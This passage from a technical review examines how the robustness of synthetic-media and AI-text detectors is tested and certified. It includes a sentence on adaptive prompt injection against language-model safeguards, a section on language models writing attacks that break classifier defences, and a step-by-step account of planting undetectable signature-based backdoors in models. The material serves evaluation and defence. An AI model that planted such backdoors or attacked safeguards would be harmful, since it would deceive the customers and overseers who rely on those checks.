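These positions are compatible if AutoAttack is treated as a minimum test, and any detector that passes is then attacked by someone who has studied how that detector works. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for safeguards of language models. On one model, the highest attack success rate against each safeguard, averaged across safeguards, was 21.7% in fixed tests and 41.8% in adaptive ones.

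### Testing the attacks themselves

Because the strength of the attack matters this much, it should be measured, and *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) does so for 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from public software libraries and from the attacks' inventors. It runs them all on the same image classifiers with the same limit on queries. A query is one pass through the network, either forwards to get a score or backwards to get a gradient. Counting passes stops an attack from looking good merely because it does more work in each round. The framework also keeps the best altered image that an attack finds, whereas many attack programs return the last one, which may be worse.

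The best attack on an image fools the classifier with the smallest change. For each test image, the framework takes the smallest change that any of the attacks found. Together, these changes form an imaginary best attack, and a real attack's "optimality" depends on how close it comes to the imaginary one.

To calculate it, one plots the share of images that the classifier still gets right against the perturbation budget and measures the area under the curve. A good attack pushes the curve down early, so its area is small. Let $A$ be the area for the attack in question and $A^*$ the area for the imaginary best attack. Let $B$ be the area that would result if no attack ever worked, up to the budget at which the best attack has beaten every image. Then

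$$\text{optimality} = \frac{B-A}{B-A^*}.$$

For example, suppose the classifier gets two images right, and the smallest changes that any attack finds are 2 steps for one and 4 for the other. The best curve stays at 100% up to a budget of 2 and at 50% from there to 4, so $A^* = 2 + 1 = 3$, and $B = 4$. Another attack needs 3 steps for the first image and 4 for the second, so $A = 3 + 0.5 = 3.5$ and its optimality is $(4-3.5)/(4-3)$, or 50%. At a budget of 4 both attacks succeed on every image, so a test at that budget alone would rate them equal.

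For anyone who tests detectors, the most useful result is that the same attack can be much weaker in one software library than in another. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the findings for nine networks and two image collections. On small photographs, the AdvLib library's version of APGD, an attack that RAID-Image also uses, reached an optimality of 90.9%, while the ART library's version reached 26%. The study attributes such discrepancies to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. A developer who used the weaker version could publish an inflated robustness figure in good faith. The original study also found five programming errors in attack code, some of which stopped attacks from finishing properly.

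However, the imaginary best attack used to measure optimality is only as good as the collection behind it, and all 102 programs in that collection follow gradients. If a classifier masks its gradients well enough, all of them may do badly, and the least bad would still score close to 100%. Optimality can therefore reveal a weak attack only when the collection contains a stronger one, and it can't show that the strongest is strong enough.

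### Robustness as a curve

A test at one budget also doesn't show how the model performs at other budgets. Scionis and colleagues solve this with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model. If the smallest change found for an image is 5 steps, the image counts as robust at a budget of 4 and as broken at 6. One set of runs therefore shows what share of images count as robust at each budget.

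No single attack is best for every image, so the team combined several and kept the smallest change that any of them found. They chose the combination step by step, giving more queries to the attack with the largest expected gain in optimality per extra query. This produced three ensembles, with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The team built them using 17 robust image classifiers and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model and distance.

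Judged over the whole curve, the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers for $L_1$ (the sum of all changes), on 12 for $L_2$ and on 10 for $L_\infty$. At the single budgets for which AutoAttack is normally used, the result was more mixed:

| Distance | Classifiers (of 13) on which the 12,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack | Average difference in remaining accuracy |
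|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 10 | 0.6 points in the ensemble's favour |
| $L_2$ | 13 | 1.5 points in the ensemble's favour |
| $L_\infty$ | 5 | 0.2 points in AutoAttack's favour |

For $L_\infty$, the distance that most of this research uses, AutoAttack came close to the best result in the comparison. The gap was larger for $L_2$. One classifier of everyday photographs kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack overstated its robustness by at least 4.8 points.

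The curves also show that the ranking of models can depend on the budget. Of 20 classifiers of small photographs, 17 moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's own $L_2$ ranking as the budget varied. One classifier led another by 71.1% to 58.9% at the usual budget but fell behind it at larger budgets. The type of change matters at least as much as its size. The classifier that ranked first for $L_\infty$ kept 66.7% accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255, but only 7.8% at the usual $L_1$ budget. Anyone who reports only one budget and one distance can, deliberately or not, pick the combination that makes the detector look best.

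A curve of accuracy against the attacker's budget can also help expose a broken attack. With an unlimited budget, an attacker could replace the whole image with one from another class, so accuracy has to reach zero as the budget grows. If the curve levels off well above zero, the attack isn't working properly.

Scionis and colleagues suggest that developers can save effort by rejecting a candidate model if it already looks worse after 4,000 queries than an established model does after 12,000, since extra queries can only lower a model's curve. This is a sensible rule for choosing between models, but they also conclude that the rejected model in their example is less robust at every budget. That doesn't follow, because both curves are upper bounds, and the established model's true curve may lie far below the one they measured.

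Like AttackBench, the ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks with full access to the model, a limitation that Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore do not faithfully evaluate a defence that masks its gradients or contains steps without a usable gradient. Many detectors in use have such steps, for example a program that strips invisible characters from a text, so a developer would need to add other attacks to the pool. AutoAttack already includes one attack that does not use gradients, Square.

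### When a language model writes the attack

Fitting an attack to a detector has so far taken an expert, so a detector is protected if no expert is interested in attacking it. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can do this unaided. The researchers searched more than 600,000 papers for defences of image classifiers and found 211 suitable ones with published code. They got the code from only 46 to run, which gave them 51 implementations. They also included 24 tidy versions of known defences from a self-study course.

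A program built around a language model receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and must return altered images. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean images. The benchmark's creators guided the models through the steps a human expert would take: get the defence to run, obtain a usable gradient from it, try a one-step attack, and extend that attack to many steps.

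Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only six of the 51 research implementations (one figure caption in the paper says nine). Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 13 exercises and 11 research implementations (about 21%). It got 31 of the 51 implementations to run, obtained gradients for 22 and completed the one-step attack on 13. Most of its failures therefore came before it had begun to attack the defence. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that this version does not have.

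The 40 implementations that withstood Claude 3.7 Sonnet are not shown to be robust, since some may have survived because their code is old or untidy. A successful attack doesn't conclusively show that a defence method is weak either, because the benchmark's creators say they may have run simplified or badly configured versions of some defences.

The cost of an attempt, between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence depending on the model, may matter more than the success rate. At that price, a pass that relied on nobody bothering to write a tailored attack is worth much less. The 21% success rate dates from March 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, so it is better treated as a floor than as an estimate of what they can do now. Commercial detectors have some protection because their code is usually secret, whereas the benchmark gives the attacker the code. But a developer has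 the code and can run such attacks cheaply before each release.

### One text detector, four success rates

*Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result depends on the search for attacks. The researchers tried four kinds of alteration on a detector of machine-written text that they had built themselves.

| Alteration | Machine-written texts that passed as human |
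|---|---|
| Optimised separately for each text, with full access | 99.3% |
| One optimised addition for all texts | 0% |
| Quotation marks and attribution to a source | 8.5% |
| Typing errors | 3.3% |

(The paper's prose contradicts the last figure, since it reports that typing errors slightly improved the detector's accuracy.)

A tester who had tried only the single addition for all texts would have reported a perfect defence. But the 99.3% isn't the detector's failure rate in practice either, because the texts behind it had broken syntax, repetitions and nonsense words, and people could easily tell they had been tampered with. A student could not hand in such an essay, although a spammer who only needs to get past an automatic filter might still use such text. For the student, the relevant number is the success rate of the best alteration that still reads well. None of the four figures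 measures this, but the simple changes show that it is at least 8.5%, if a few quotation marks and an attribution would not look odd in the essay.

Sandhan and colleagues consider their detector most sensitive to simple stylistic changes. Their own results hardly support that, since the optimised attack was more than eleven times as successful, but more people could make the simple changes.

### What 300 failures are worth

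Suppose a tester runs 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. If each attack had a probability $p$ of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{300}$. At $p = 1\%$ this chance is 4.9%. A higher success rate would make the result even less likely, so the tester can be 95% confident that $p$ is no higher than about 1%. The general formula for $n$ failures and a confidence of $1-\delta$ is

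$$p \;\le\; 1-\delta^{1/n} \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is almost exactly 3, which gives a convenient rule: divide 3 by the number of failures.

An attacker whose attacks each have a 1% chance of success will probably get through if allowed 100 tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the tester would need to run about 5,840 attacks and see none succeed. It may be easier to limit the number of tries, for example by locking an account after several failed identity checks.

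Both calculations make the strong assumption that attempts are independent. If the 300 attacks were ten variants each of 30 images, the variants of one image would probably succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the test amounts to 30 trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. An attacker's attempts are not always independent either. If 1% of images are easy to disguise and the rest are impossible, 100 attempts on the same image are no better than one, but an attacker who can try 100 different images still has a 63% chance of at least one success.

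Even with perfect independence, the bound holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If Sandhan and colleagues had tried their single addition on 300 texts without success, they could have been 95% confident that it works on at most 1% of similar texts. That bound would have been correct, but an attacker optimising each text separately would still have succeeded 99.3% of the time. Attackers look for the method that works best and keep using it, rather than drawing methods at random from the tester's collection.

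### Reporting a failed search

In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study paraphrases that fool programs for judging whether financial news is good or bad. One paraphrase that keeps the meaning but changes the verdict is enough to show that a program can be fooled, but a failed search rules out only the paraphrases it tried. They argue that because the statistical bound "bounds the procedure", researchers should report failed attacks together with the search procedure used, and should not present the failure as robustness against every paraphrase.

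Their mathematics also shows when a failed search would prove more. They treat small changes of wording as points in a space with several dimensions, and assume that the program's score changes linearly across it. If every permitted change lies close to one the tester has tried, a failed search also rules out success everywhere nearby. With gaps of up to a tenth of the budget, for instance, it guarantees that no change within 80% of the budget would succeed.

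This is hardly practical for a blind search, because the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 32 dimensions, the smallest number used in the experiments, gaps of a tenth would require about $10^{32}$ paraphrases. But a tester who knows the program's internals can work out in which direction the score is most sensitive and search along that line. Ten evenly spaced points on it come within a tenth of the worst case. Ten failed attacks can therefore be better evidence than a million blind ones, if the tester has found the right line and the straight-line assumption holds. These conditions are doubtful for real text, since there may be no actual sentence at the point the calculation picks out.

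Without the procedure, a reader can't tell these cases apart. A report that "no attack succeeded" should at least state what the attacker knew, which implementation of each attack the tester used, how many steps, restarts and queries each attack was allowed, and whether anyone adapted it to the detector. It should also include the budget curve. AttackBench's comparison of two libraries shows that naming the attack is not enough.

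### A weakness that black-box tests cannot find

The weaknesses so far were accidental, but a dishonest developer could build one in. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such a developer can hide a backdoor that no efficient black-box test can find. The backdoor is a secret way to change the model's decision on any input by altering the input slightly.

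The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. Applied to an image detector, it could work as follows:

1. The developer adds a routine that reads an inconspicuous part of each image, such as the lowest bits of certain pixels.
2. The routine checks whether these bits are a valid signature for the rest of the image.
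3. If they are, the detector gives the answer that the key holder wants.
4. If they are not, the detector behaves exactly as the honest version would.

A tester would have to produce a valid signature without the key to find an image on which the detector with the backdoor and the one without it differ, and a secure signature scheme makes that infeasible. Both versions are equally accurate on ordinary images, and attacks that use only the detector's outputs work no better against the version with the backdoor. But the key holder can get any fake image past that version.

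The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the tester has limited computing power, because unlimited guessing would eventually find a valid signature. The tester must also be limited to submitting inputs and observing outputs, since someone who inspects the network could notice the checking routine. For some special types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also hide a backdoor from testers who have the complete network and its training data, but this requires further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

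The theorem shows that even extensive black-box testing can miss a weakness. This matters most to customers who use a detector over the internet or have a contractor train it, and can only send it inputs and look at the answers. If the alteration that triggers a backdoor fits within the stated budget, no valid certificate can exist for the affected input, which is a strong reason to look for proofs as well as attacks. None of this is evidence that any detector on the market has a backdoor, and accidental weaknesses may be much easier to find.

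## Do benchmark scores predict how a detector performs in use?

Most tests of text detectors alter only the machine-written texts and compare them with unaltered human writing. In practice, people also run their own writing through translation programs, paraphrasers and grammar checkers, and the detector has to classify the result. Even an accurate score from such a test can therefore leave out a large number of false alarms on altered human writing.

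### Altering the human texts too

Shill and Nandi measured the difference by applying every alteration to both human-written and machine-written text. They took 1,440 human-written and 720 machine-written documents from RAID-Text, with its 11 alterations, and the same numbers from another public collection, DetectRL, with seven alterations. They tested nine detectors, giving 162 combinations of detector and alteration. They kept each detector at the threshold where it flagged 1% of clean human texts. On clean human texts not used to set the thresholds, the detectors flagged an average of 1.1% for RAID-Text and 0.9% for DetectRL, so any false alarms beyond those rates must come from the alterations.

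For each combination, they calculated AUROC in two ways:

$$\text{one-sided} = P\big(S(M_a) > S(H)\big) \qquad \text{two-sided} = P\big(S(M_a) > S(H_a)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the detector's score, $M_a$ is an altered machine text, $H$ is a clean human text, and $H_a$ is a human text with the same alteration. The one-sided AUROC was higher than on clean text in 39 of the 162 combinations, and 31 of those gains were statistically significant. In the two-sided comparison, no combination was significantly better than on clean text, and 93 were significantly worse.

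Zero-width characters show how the apparent gains arise. They raised the scores of machine texts by 1.4 times the normal gap between the two classes, and the scores of human texts by 2.3 times that gap. The AUROC of the detector based on word probabilities rose from 0.752 to 0.996 in the one-sided test, but was 0.576 in the two-sided test. The detector flagged 95% of the altered machine texts and 98% of the altered human texts. On DetectRL, it and a closely related detector flagged all 1,440 altered human texts.

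Few honest writers insert invisible characters, so the results for more ordinary changes matter more. The table gives the share of human texts in DetectRL that four of the detectors flagged:

| Detector | Clean | Paraphrased | Polished by a language model | Translated and back | Zero-width characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 1% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 31% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 1% | 14% | 13% | 0% | 1% |
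| RADAR | 1% | 12% | 9% | 37% | 2% |
| Word probabilities | 1% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 100% |

Whether all of these are false alarms depends on the rules. A university that forbids students from polishing their essays with a language model might count a flag on a polished essay as a success. That defence is much weaker for RADAR's 37%, because a person who writes in one language and translates the text into another is still its author.

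Choosing the detector with the best clean score does not help either. Fast-DetectGPT compares a text with what a language model would be likely to write, and it can use different models to do this. When Shill and Nandi replaced GPT-Neo with the larger pair of models that its developers recommend, Fast-DetectGPT's clean AUROC on RAID-Text rose from 0.828 to 0.854. But it also flagged 99.9% of human texts with zero-width characters, up from 2%.

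Cleaning the text before scoring it removes the extreme cases. Cleaning can strip zero-width characters, collapse extra spaces and replace look-alike letters. Collapsing spaces restored detection to between 90% and 100% of its normal level, and replacing look-alikes restored it to between 86% and 104%. A table of 47 look-alikes caused no extra false alarms, but the full Unicode list of 1,861 rewrote 15% of the clean RAID-Text documents and made four of the nine detectors flag more human texts. Cleaning doesn't undo changes of wording, so the most realistic false alarms remain.

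These results cover English texts from 2024 and detectors that anyone can download. Commercial services may behave differently, but a one-sided test would not show whether they do.

### How AUROC can rise while a detector catches less

Paraphrasing raised the AUROC of Binoculars but lowered its TPR. Both changes were statistically significant, and a small example shows how they can occur together.

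Suppose five human texts score 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and the threshold is 0.75, just above the highest of them.

1. Four machine texts score 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. The detector catches three of the four, or 75%. The three high scorers each beat all five human texts, and the last beats one, so the machine text wins 16 of the 20 pairs and AUROC is 0.80.
2. A paraphraser makes the machine texts more alike, and they now score 0.95, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.60.
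3. The text that rose from 0.10 to 0.60 has overtaken three more human texts. The text that dropped from 0.95 to 0.60 has fallen behind only one. The machine text now wins 18 pairs, and AUROC is 0.90.
4. Both texts at 0.60 are below the threshold, so the detector catches only two of the four, or 50%.

Raising a text's score from far below the threshold to slightly below it can increase a detector's AUROC, but it makes no difference to anyone who acts on the flags.

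Binoculars' two-sided AUROC was 0.81 after paraphrasing, compared with 0.85 on clean text, so the gain disappears when the human texts are paraphrased too. A user can't tell even from the two-sided AUROC that the detector flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts in RAID-Text. They need to know how often the detector flags human and machine texts at the operating threshold, with both rates measured on altered inputs.

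### When nearly everything is genuine

Benchmarks often contain about as many synthetic items as genuine ones, but synthetic items are presumably rare on most platforms. Suppose a platform checks a million items a day, of which 1% are synthetic. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch 9,000 of the 10,000 synthetic items but also flag 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

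If $\pi$ is the share of synthetic items, the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

An attack that lowers the TPR to 30% reduces the hits to 3,000 and leaves the false alarms where they were. Innocent alterations can do comparable damage. Suppose one genuine item in ten is a paraphrased text, and the detector flags 14% of those, as Binoculars did, and 1% of the rest:

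| Case | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 90%, FPR 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Attack lowers TPR to 30% | 3,000 | 9,900 | 23% |
| TPR 90%, a tenth of genuine items paraphrased | 9,000 | 22,770 | 28% |

The FPR would have to be about 0.1% for nine flags in ten to be correct at a TPR of 90%. Few benchmarks are large enough to show an FPR that low. When a test produces no false alarms, the upper limit on the FPR is roughly 3 divided by the number of genuine items, so a tester would need about 3,000 genuine items with no false alarms. Shill and Nandi checked their thresholds on 720 human texts from each collection, where even a perfect result would show only that the FPR is below about 0.4%.

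### Where the "45–50%" comes from

For deepfakes, NIST's *GenAI* programme reports that detectors lose 45–50% of their performance when they move from academic tests to operational use. The figure probably comes from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which reported the same range. Published detectors had an average AUROC 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images on that paper's collection than on the test sets their developers had used.

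The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, all from 2024. Most came from people who had submitted suspicious material to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, and some from posts that X users had marked as possibly manipulated. A team of seven traced original sources, looked for signs of manipulation and left out anything they could not judge real or fake. They tested three freely available detectors for each medium.

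A drop of 50% sounds as if the detectors had lost half their ability. In fact, they had lost nearly all of it, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. One audio detector went from 1.00 to 0.43, and the best of the nine, a video detector, from 0.96 to 0.63. (The paper's own table gives an average drop of about 41% for video. The audio and image figures do match.)

But NIST's sentence is about "current AI detection systems" in general, and the best commercial products did much better, with AUROCs of 0.79 for video, 0.93 for audio and 0.90 for images. The audio figure is somewhat inflated because, when sources did not settle whether a voice was synthetic, the team labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of it and at least two commercial detectors agreed. The collection also isn't a representative sample of the material a deployed detector receives. People sent in what they could not judge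 for themselves, so it is probably harder than an average day's uploads.

It also contains far more fakes, which make up about 63% of its images. The best commercial image detector's flags were correct 99% of the time. It caught 71% of the fakes, which implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 1.2% of the real images. If only 1% of images were fake, the same detector's flags would be correct about 37% of the time.

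### Political deepfakes, by supplier

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors from different kinds of suppliers on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which collects material that circulated on social media, mostly in the United States. The database includes simple edits and genuine pictures that somebody had called fake. Ten professional annotators labelled each item, and specialists in political deepfakes re-examined the items the annotators disagreed about.

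| Supplier | Detectors | AUROC, images | AUROC, videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 12 | 0.49–0.75 | 0.55–0.74 |
| US defence research programme (SemaFor) | 3 | 0.30–0.57 | 0.51–0.66 |
| Companies | 9 for images, 3 for videos | 0.39–0.96 | 0.45–0.78 |
| Paid general-purpose AI models | 4 | 0.65–0.97 | 0.72–0.85 |
| Free general-purpose AI models | 6 | 0.54–0.74 | 0.27–0.52 |

Paid detectors did better than free ones on average, but on images they ranged from worse than guessing to excellent. Some paid models can also search the web, so they may recognise a famous fake from news reports. That is useful to a journalist, but it won't help with a fake that nobody has written about yet.

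Most of the items are fake, so accuracy is a misleading measure. A program that called everything fake would be right on 86.2% of the images and 81.5% of the videos. Only four of the nine commercial tools were more accurate than that on images, and none of the three tested on videos were.

F3Net, the most accurate university detector on images, scored 89.4%. Its published error rates are consistent with a test on 173 fake and 15 genuine images in which it caught 168 of the fakes but also labeled all 15 genuine images as fake. Labeling every image fake would have scored 92% on such a test.

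The commercial tool Hive had the opposite problem with videos. It let 93 of 141 fake videos pass and flagged three of the 32 genuine ones. Lin and colleagues interpret its "false acceptance rate" of 66% as a tendency to flag real videos, but that rate is the share of fakes it let pass. Hive's AUROC of 0.78 was the highest of the three commercial tools, so a lower threshold would probably have worked better. However, an ordinary user has no labelled videos to help choose one.

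The full set contains only 32 genuine images, too few to estimate an FPR reliably. Reality Defender, the most accurate tool on images at 93.5%, appears to have flagged four of them as fake, or 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 29%. The database is good evidence that many detectors miss political fakes, but much weaker evidence of how often the better ones would flag genuine images.

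### Four causes of the gap

A platform differs from a laboratory test in several ways at once, so an overall drop in AUROC doesn't show what went wrong. Four causes call for different remedies:

- generators that the detector's developers did not have;
- ordinary processing, such as compression and resizing;
- hostile alteration, meant to defeat the detector;
- faults in the test set itself, whose contents may have leaked, aged or carried wrong labels.

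### Unfamiliar generators

*Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested detectors of synthetic speech on 13 generators and 21 sources of genuine recordings, from podcasts to digitised cassettes. Twelve teams submitted their detectors as programs, which the organisers ran without internet access on recordings that no team had seen. Each program had to decide whether a recording was genuine or synthetic, as well as score it, so the results reflect the thresholds the detectors actually used.

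The winning team, from the Politecnico di Milano, caught 79% of the synthetic recordings and flagged 5% of the genuine ones. For each generator, the organisers report balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of genuine recordings that pass. These figures imply that the team caught about 99% of the speech from ElevenLabs, a popular service, but only about 47% from Zonos and 41% from Edge, two newer generators. The team also caught just 57% of the speech from Hierspeech, an older but obscure system, so novelty isn't the only difficulty.

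As noted earlier, most text detectors' scores depend more on which model generated the text than on which attack was used. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but scored 0.430 on texts that MPT, an older open model, generated by random sampling. A developer can therefore change a benchmark result more by choosing the generators than by choosing the attacks.

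Retraining detectors on recent data partly fixes this. Two of the video detectors in Deepfake-Eval-2024 were 21.3 percentage points less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, the newer type of generator. After Chandra and colleagues retrained the detectors on 60% of their collection, the gap on the remaining 40% shrank to 5.4 points. One detector's AUROC for all videos rose from 0.63 to 0.82. Image detectors improved much less, perhaps because there were too few images to learn from.

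A benchmark can estimate how a detector will perform on future generators by keeping the newest existing ones out of the training data and testing on them. The result is a fair forecast only if the next generator differs from today's about as much as today's differ from their predecessors.

### Ordinary processing

In its second task, SAFE applied 18 common forms of processing to the synthetic recordings, including MP3 compression, changes of pitch and telephone filters. The winning team's TPR fell from 79% to 67%. Among the forms of processing that hurt every team, added noise did the most damage, lowering the winner's TPR to about 47%. Some processing made detection easier. The winner caught more than 90% of the synthetic recordings compressed with either of two neural codecs, which rebuild the sound with a neural network, probably because these codecs work much like the final stage of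 a speech generator.

The organisers left the genuine recordings unprocessed, so SAFE has the same weakness as one-sided tests of text detectors. A detector that had learned to flag compressed speech would have looked robust. The variety of genuine sources only partly makes up for this, but it did expose another problem. The winner's balanced accuracy of 62% on a collection of Arabic speech implies that it flagged about 55% of those genuine recordings. This one source out of 21 accounts for roughly half of the detector's false alarms, which the overall FPR of 5% doesn't show.

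In tests on political deepfakes, further processing had little effect on most detectors' scores. Lin and colleagues compressed, blurred and rotated the items and changed their colours and brightness, and the AUROC of most university and government detectors stayed within 10% of its original value. They suggest that social media platforms had already compressed and altered the items before anyone collected them. If so, the result shows that the detectors can handle a second round of processing, but not how much the first round had already reduced their performance.

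This is the easiest of the four causes for a benchmark to deal with. The usual operations are known and take little compute, and testers can apply them to both genuine and synthetic items.

### Hostile alteration

For SAFE's third task, the organisers altered synthetic speech in ways they had chosen because they fooled the organisers' own detectors. They added car noise or reverberation, or played the speech through a loudspeaker and recorded it again, none of which takes technical skill. The winner's TPR fell to 39%, and to about 24% when all three alterations were combined. Genuine recordings often contain car noise and echoes too, but the organisers did not add any to the genuine recordings in the test. Nobody knows, therefore, how many false alarms a detector would produce if its developer lowered the threshold to catch the altered fakes.

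An attacker can also plan for the processing that a platform will apply. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, looked for an alteration $\delta$ of a synthetic image $x$ that still works after random resizing, compression and screenshot-like distortion:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\,\ell\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\ \text{real}\big)\big]$$

Here $t$ is a randomly chosen form of processing, $f$ is the detector, and the loss $\ell$ is low when the detector classifies the processed image as real. The method is PGD, except that in each round it runs the altered image through simulated processing before calculating the gradient, which favours changes that survive processing. The alteration was limited to 16/255 and to a strip at the top or bottom of the image, covering 22% of its height, where people often put captions.

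Without an attack, a detector built on CLIP had an AUROC of 0.996 and let 5.5% of the synthetic images pass. With a separate alteration for each image, the AUROC fell to 0.705 and 78% passed. With a single alteration for all images, 34.5% passed. The detector's expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident it is and how often it is right, rose from 0.17 to 0.25. The study calls this a collapse, although calibration was already poor at 0.17.

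These numbers need confirmation. The study reports an accuracy of 88.5% for the attack that let 78% of the fakes pass, but accuracy on a balanced set of images could be no higher than 61% with that many fakes passing. A second table, apparently for the same conditions, gives an AUROC of 0.938 and 35.6% passing, close to the results for the single shared alteration. The near-perfect clean score may also be partly due to the data. The genuine pictures came from STL-10, and the team had to enlarge them from 96 by 96 pixels to 224 by 224, which left a blur that could have helped the detector tell them from the fakes.

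Budhkar and colleagues also did not report how the detector does on images that are only resized and compressed. Their results show that an attack can survive processing, but not how much of the loss in performance processing alone would have caused. Testing each image in four versions (clean, processed, attacked, and attacked then processed) would separate the two causes. Even then, a benchmark can keep up with attacks only if someone develops new ones against each new detector.

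### Tests that leak, age or carry wrong labels

A published test set becomes less useful when developers train on it, or even just try one version of a detector after another until the score improves. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes several precautions the organisers took against this at NTIRE, a workshop on image restoration and related problems. Participants received 1,000 unlabelled test images 24 hours before the deadline and could submit results once. The organisers then ran the best teams' programs themselves on another 1,000 images that no participant had seen.

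All seven of those teams scored lower on the private images:

| Final rank | AUROC, public test | AUROC, private test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| 3 | 0.923 | 0.869 |
| 4 | 0.878 | 0.852 |
| 5 | 0.846 | 0.801 |
| 6 | 0.843 | 0.793 |
| 7 | 0.842 | 0.762 |

The team with the best public score came third on the private set, but the other teams kept their order, and the organisers do not suspect anyone of training on the test images. The drops in score between the two sets don't measure leakage, because the private set was also harder, with one more method of making fakes and two more unusual kinds of image damage. Two sets drawn from the same pool, one public and one private, would isolate leakage, and a third set could then hold the new material. The challenge also reports only AUROC, which the organisers chose to avoid problems with thresholds, but a user of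 the detector still has to deal with those problems.

Participants can learn about secret test data from their scores alone. SAFE's participants never saw the recordings, but they received scores on part of the test and could submit up to five times a day. The winner's balanced accuracy rose from 52% on its first attempt, barely better than guessing, to 87%. No team had started above 65%. A buyer who uses a detector on an unfamiliar source, without labelled recordings to adjust it, may get results closer to those of a first attempt. The winner's final entry caught about 87% of speech from the seven generators that had contributed to the visible scores and about 70% from the six that had not. Trapeznikov and colleagues do not consider the difference drastic, and the hidden generators may have been harder to detect.

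A test becomes obsolete with age, even if it stays perfectly secret. The SemaFor detectors did badly on political deepfakes, probably because their developers had trained them on a few older generators and had stopped updating them. Chandra and colleagues warn that their own collection will date quickly too. Testers should collect new material regularly and repeat the test whenever the detector changes, as NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* programme also proposes. Keeping some old material in the test helps them tell whether a lower score means that the detector has got worse or that the test has got harder.

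A drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the labels. In one of DetectRL's ready-made test sets, Shill and Nandi found that 336 of the 1,008 texts labelled as human were in fact machine-written, so a perfect detector would have shown an FPR of 33%. They could discover the mistake only because the data were public, and they avoided it by drawing their own sample from the original collection. Organisers could publish a private test set once they have replaced it, so that others can at least correct the old scores.

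## How can robustness be proved instead of tested?

A proof of robustness must cover every permitted alteration, and there are far too many to try one at a time, so it needs a limit on how much the detector's verdict can vary near a given input. Randomized smoothing creates such a limit by adding noise to the input, bound propagation calculates one from the network's parameters, and a Lipschitz network has one built in. The mathematics is simplest for a detector with only two verdicts, flag or pass.

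### Randomized smoothing: a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing replaces a detector $f$ with a new detector $g$, which runs $f$ on many noisy copies of an image $x$ and returns the most common verdict. The noise is Gaussian, and the developer chooses its standard deviation $\sigma$. When colour values run from 0 to 1, copies made with $\sigma = 0.5$ look very grainy.

Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ gives the winning verdict on a noisy copy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that $g$ keeps its verdict under every alteration whose $L_2$ size is below

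$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number is less than $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses that calculation. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a 60% majority gives a radius of 0.13, a 90% majority 0.64 and a 99% majority 1.16. For scale, an attacker can change one colour value by all 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each, within an $L_2$ distance of 1.

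The proof rests on the fact that an alteration $\delta$ only moves the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with the spread of the noise, the old cloud and the new one overlap so much that $f$ can't behave very differently on them. In more detail:

1. On the cloud around $x$, $f$ gives the winning verdict with probability $p$. Nothing else about $f$ is known, so the proof assumes the worst detector that fits this number.
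2. The worst detector gives the losing verdict in the places that the move makes more likely, which lie as far as possible in the direction of $\delta$. Its decision boundary is therefore a flat plane at right angles to $\delta$.
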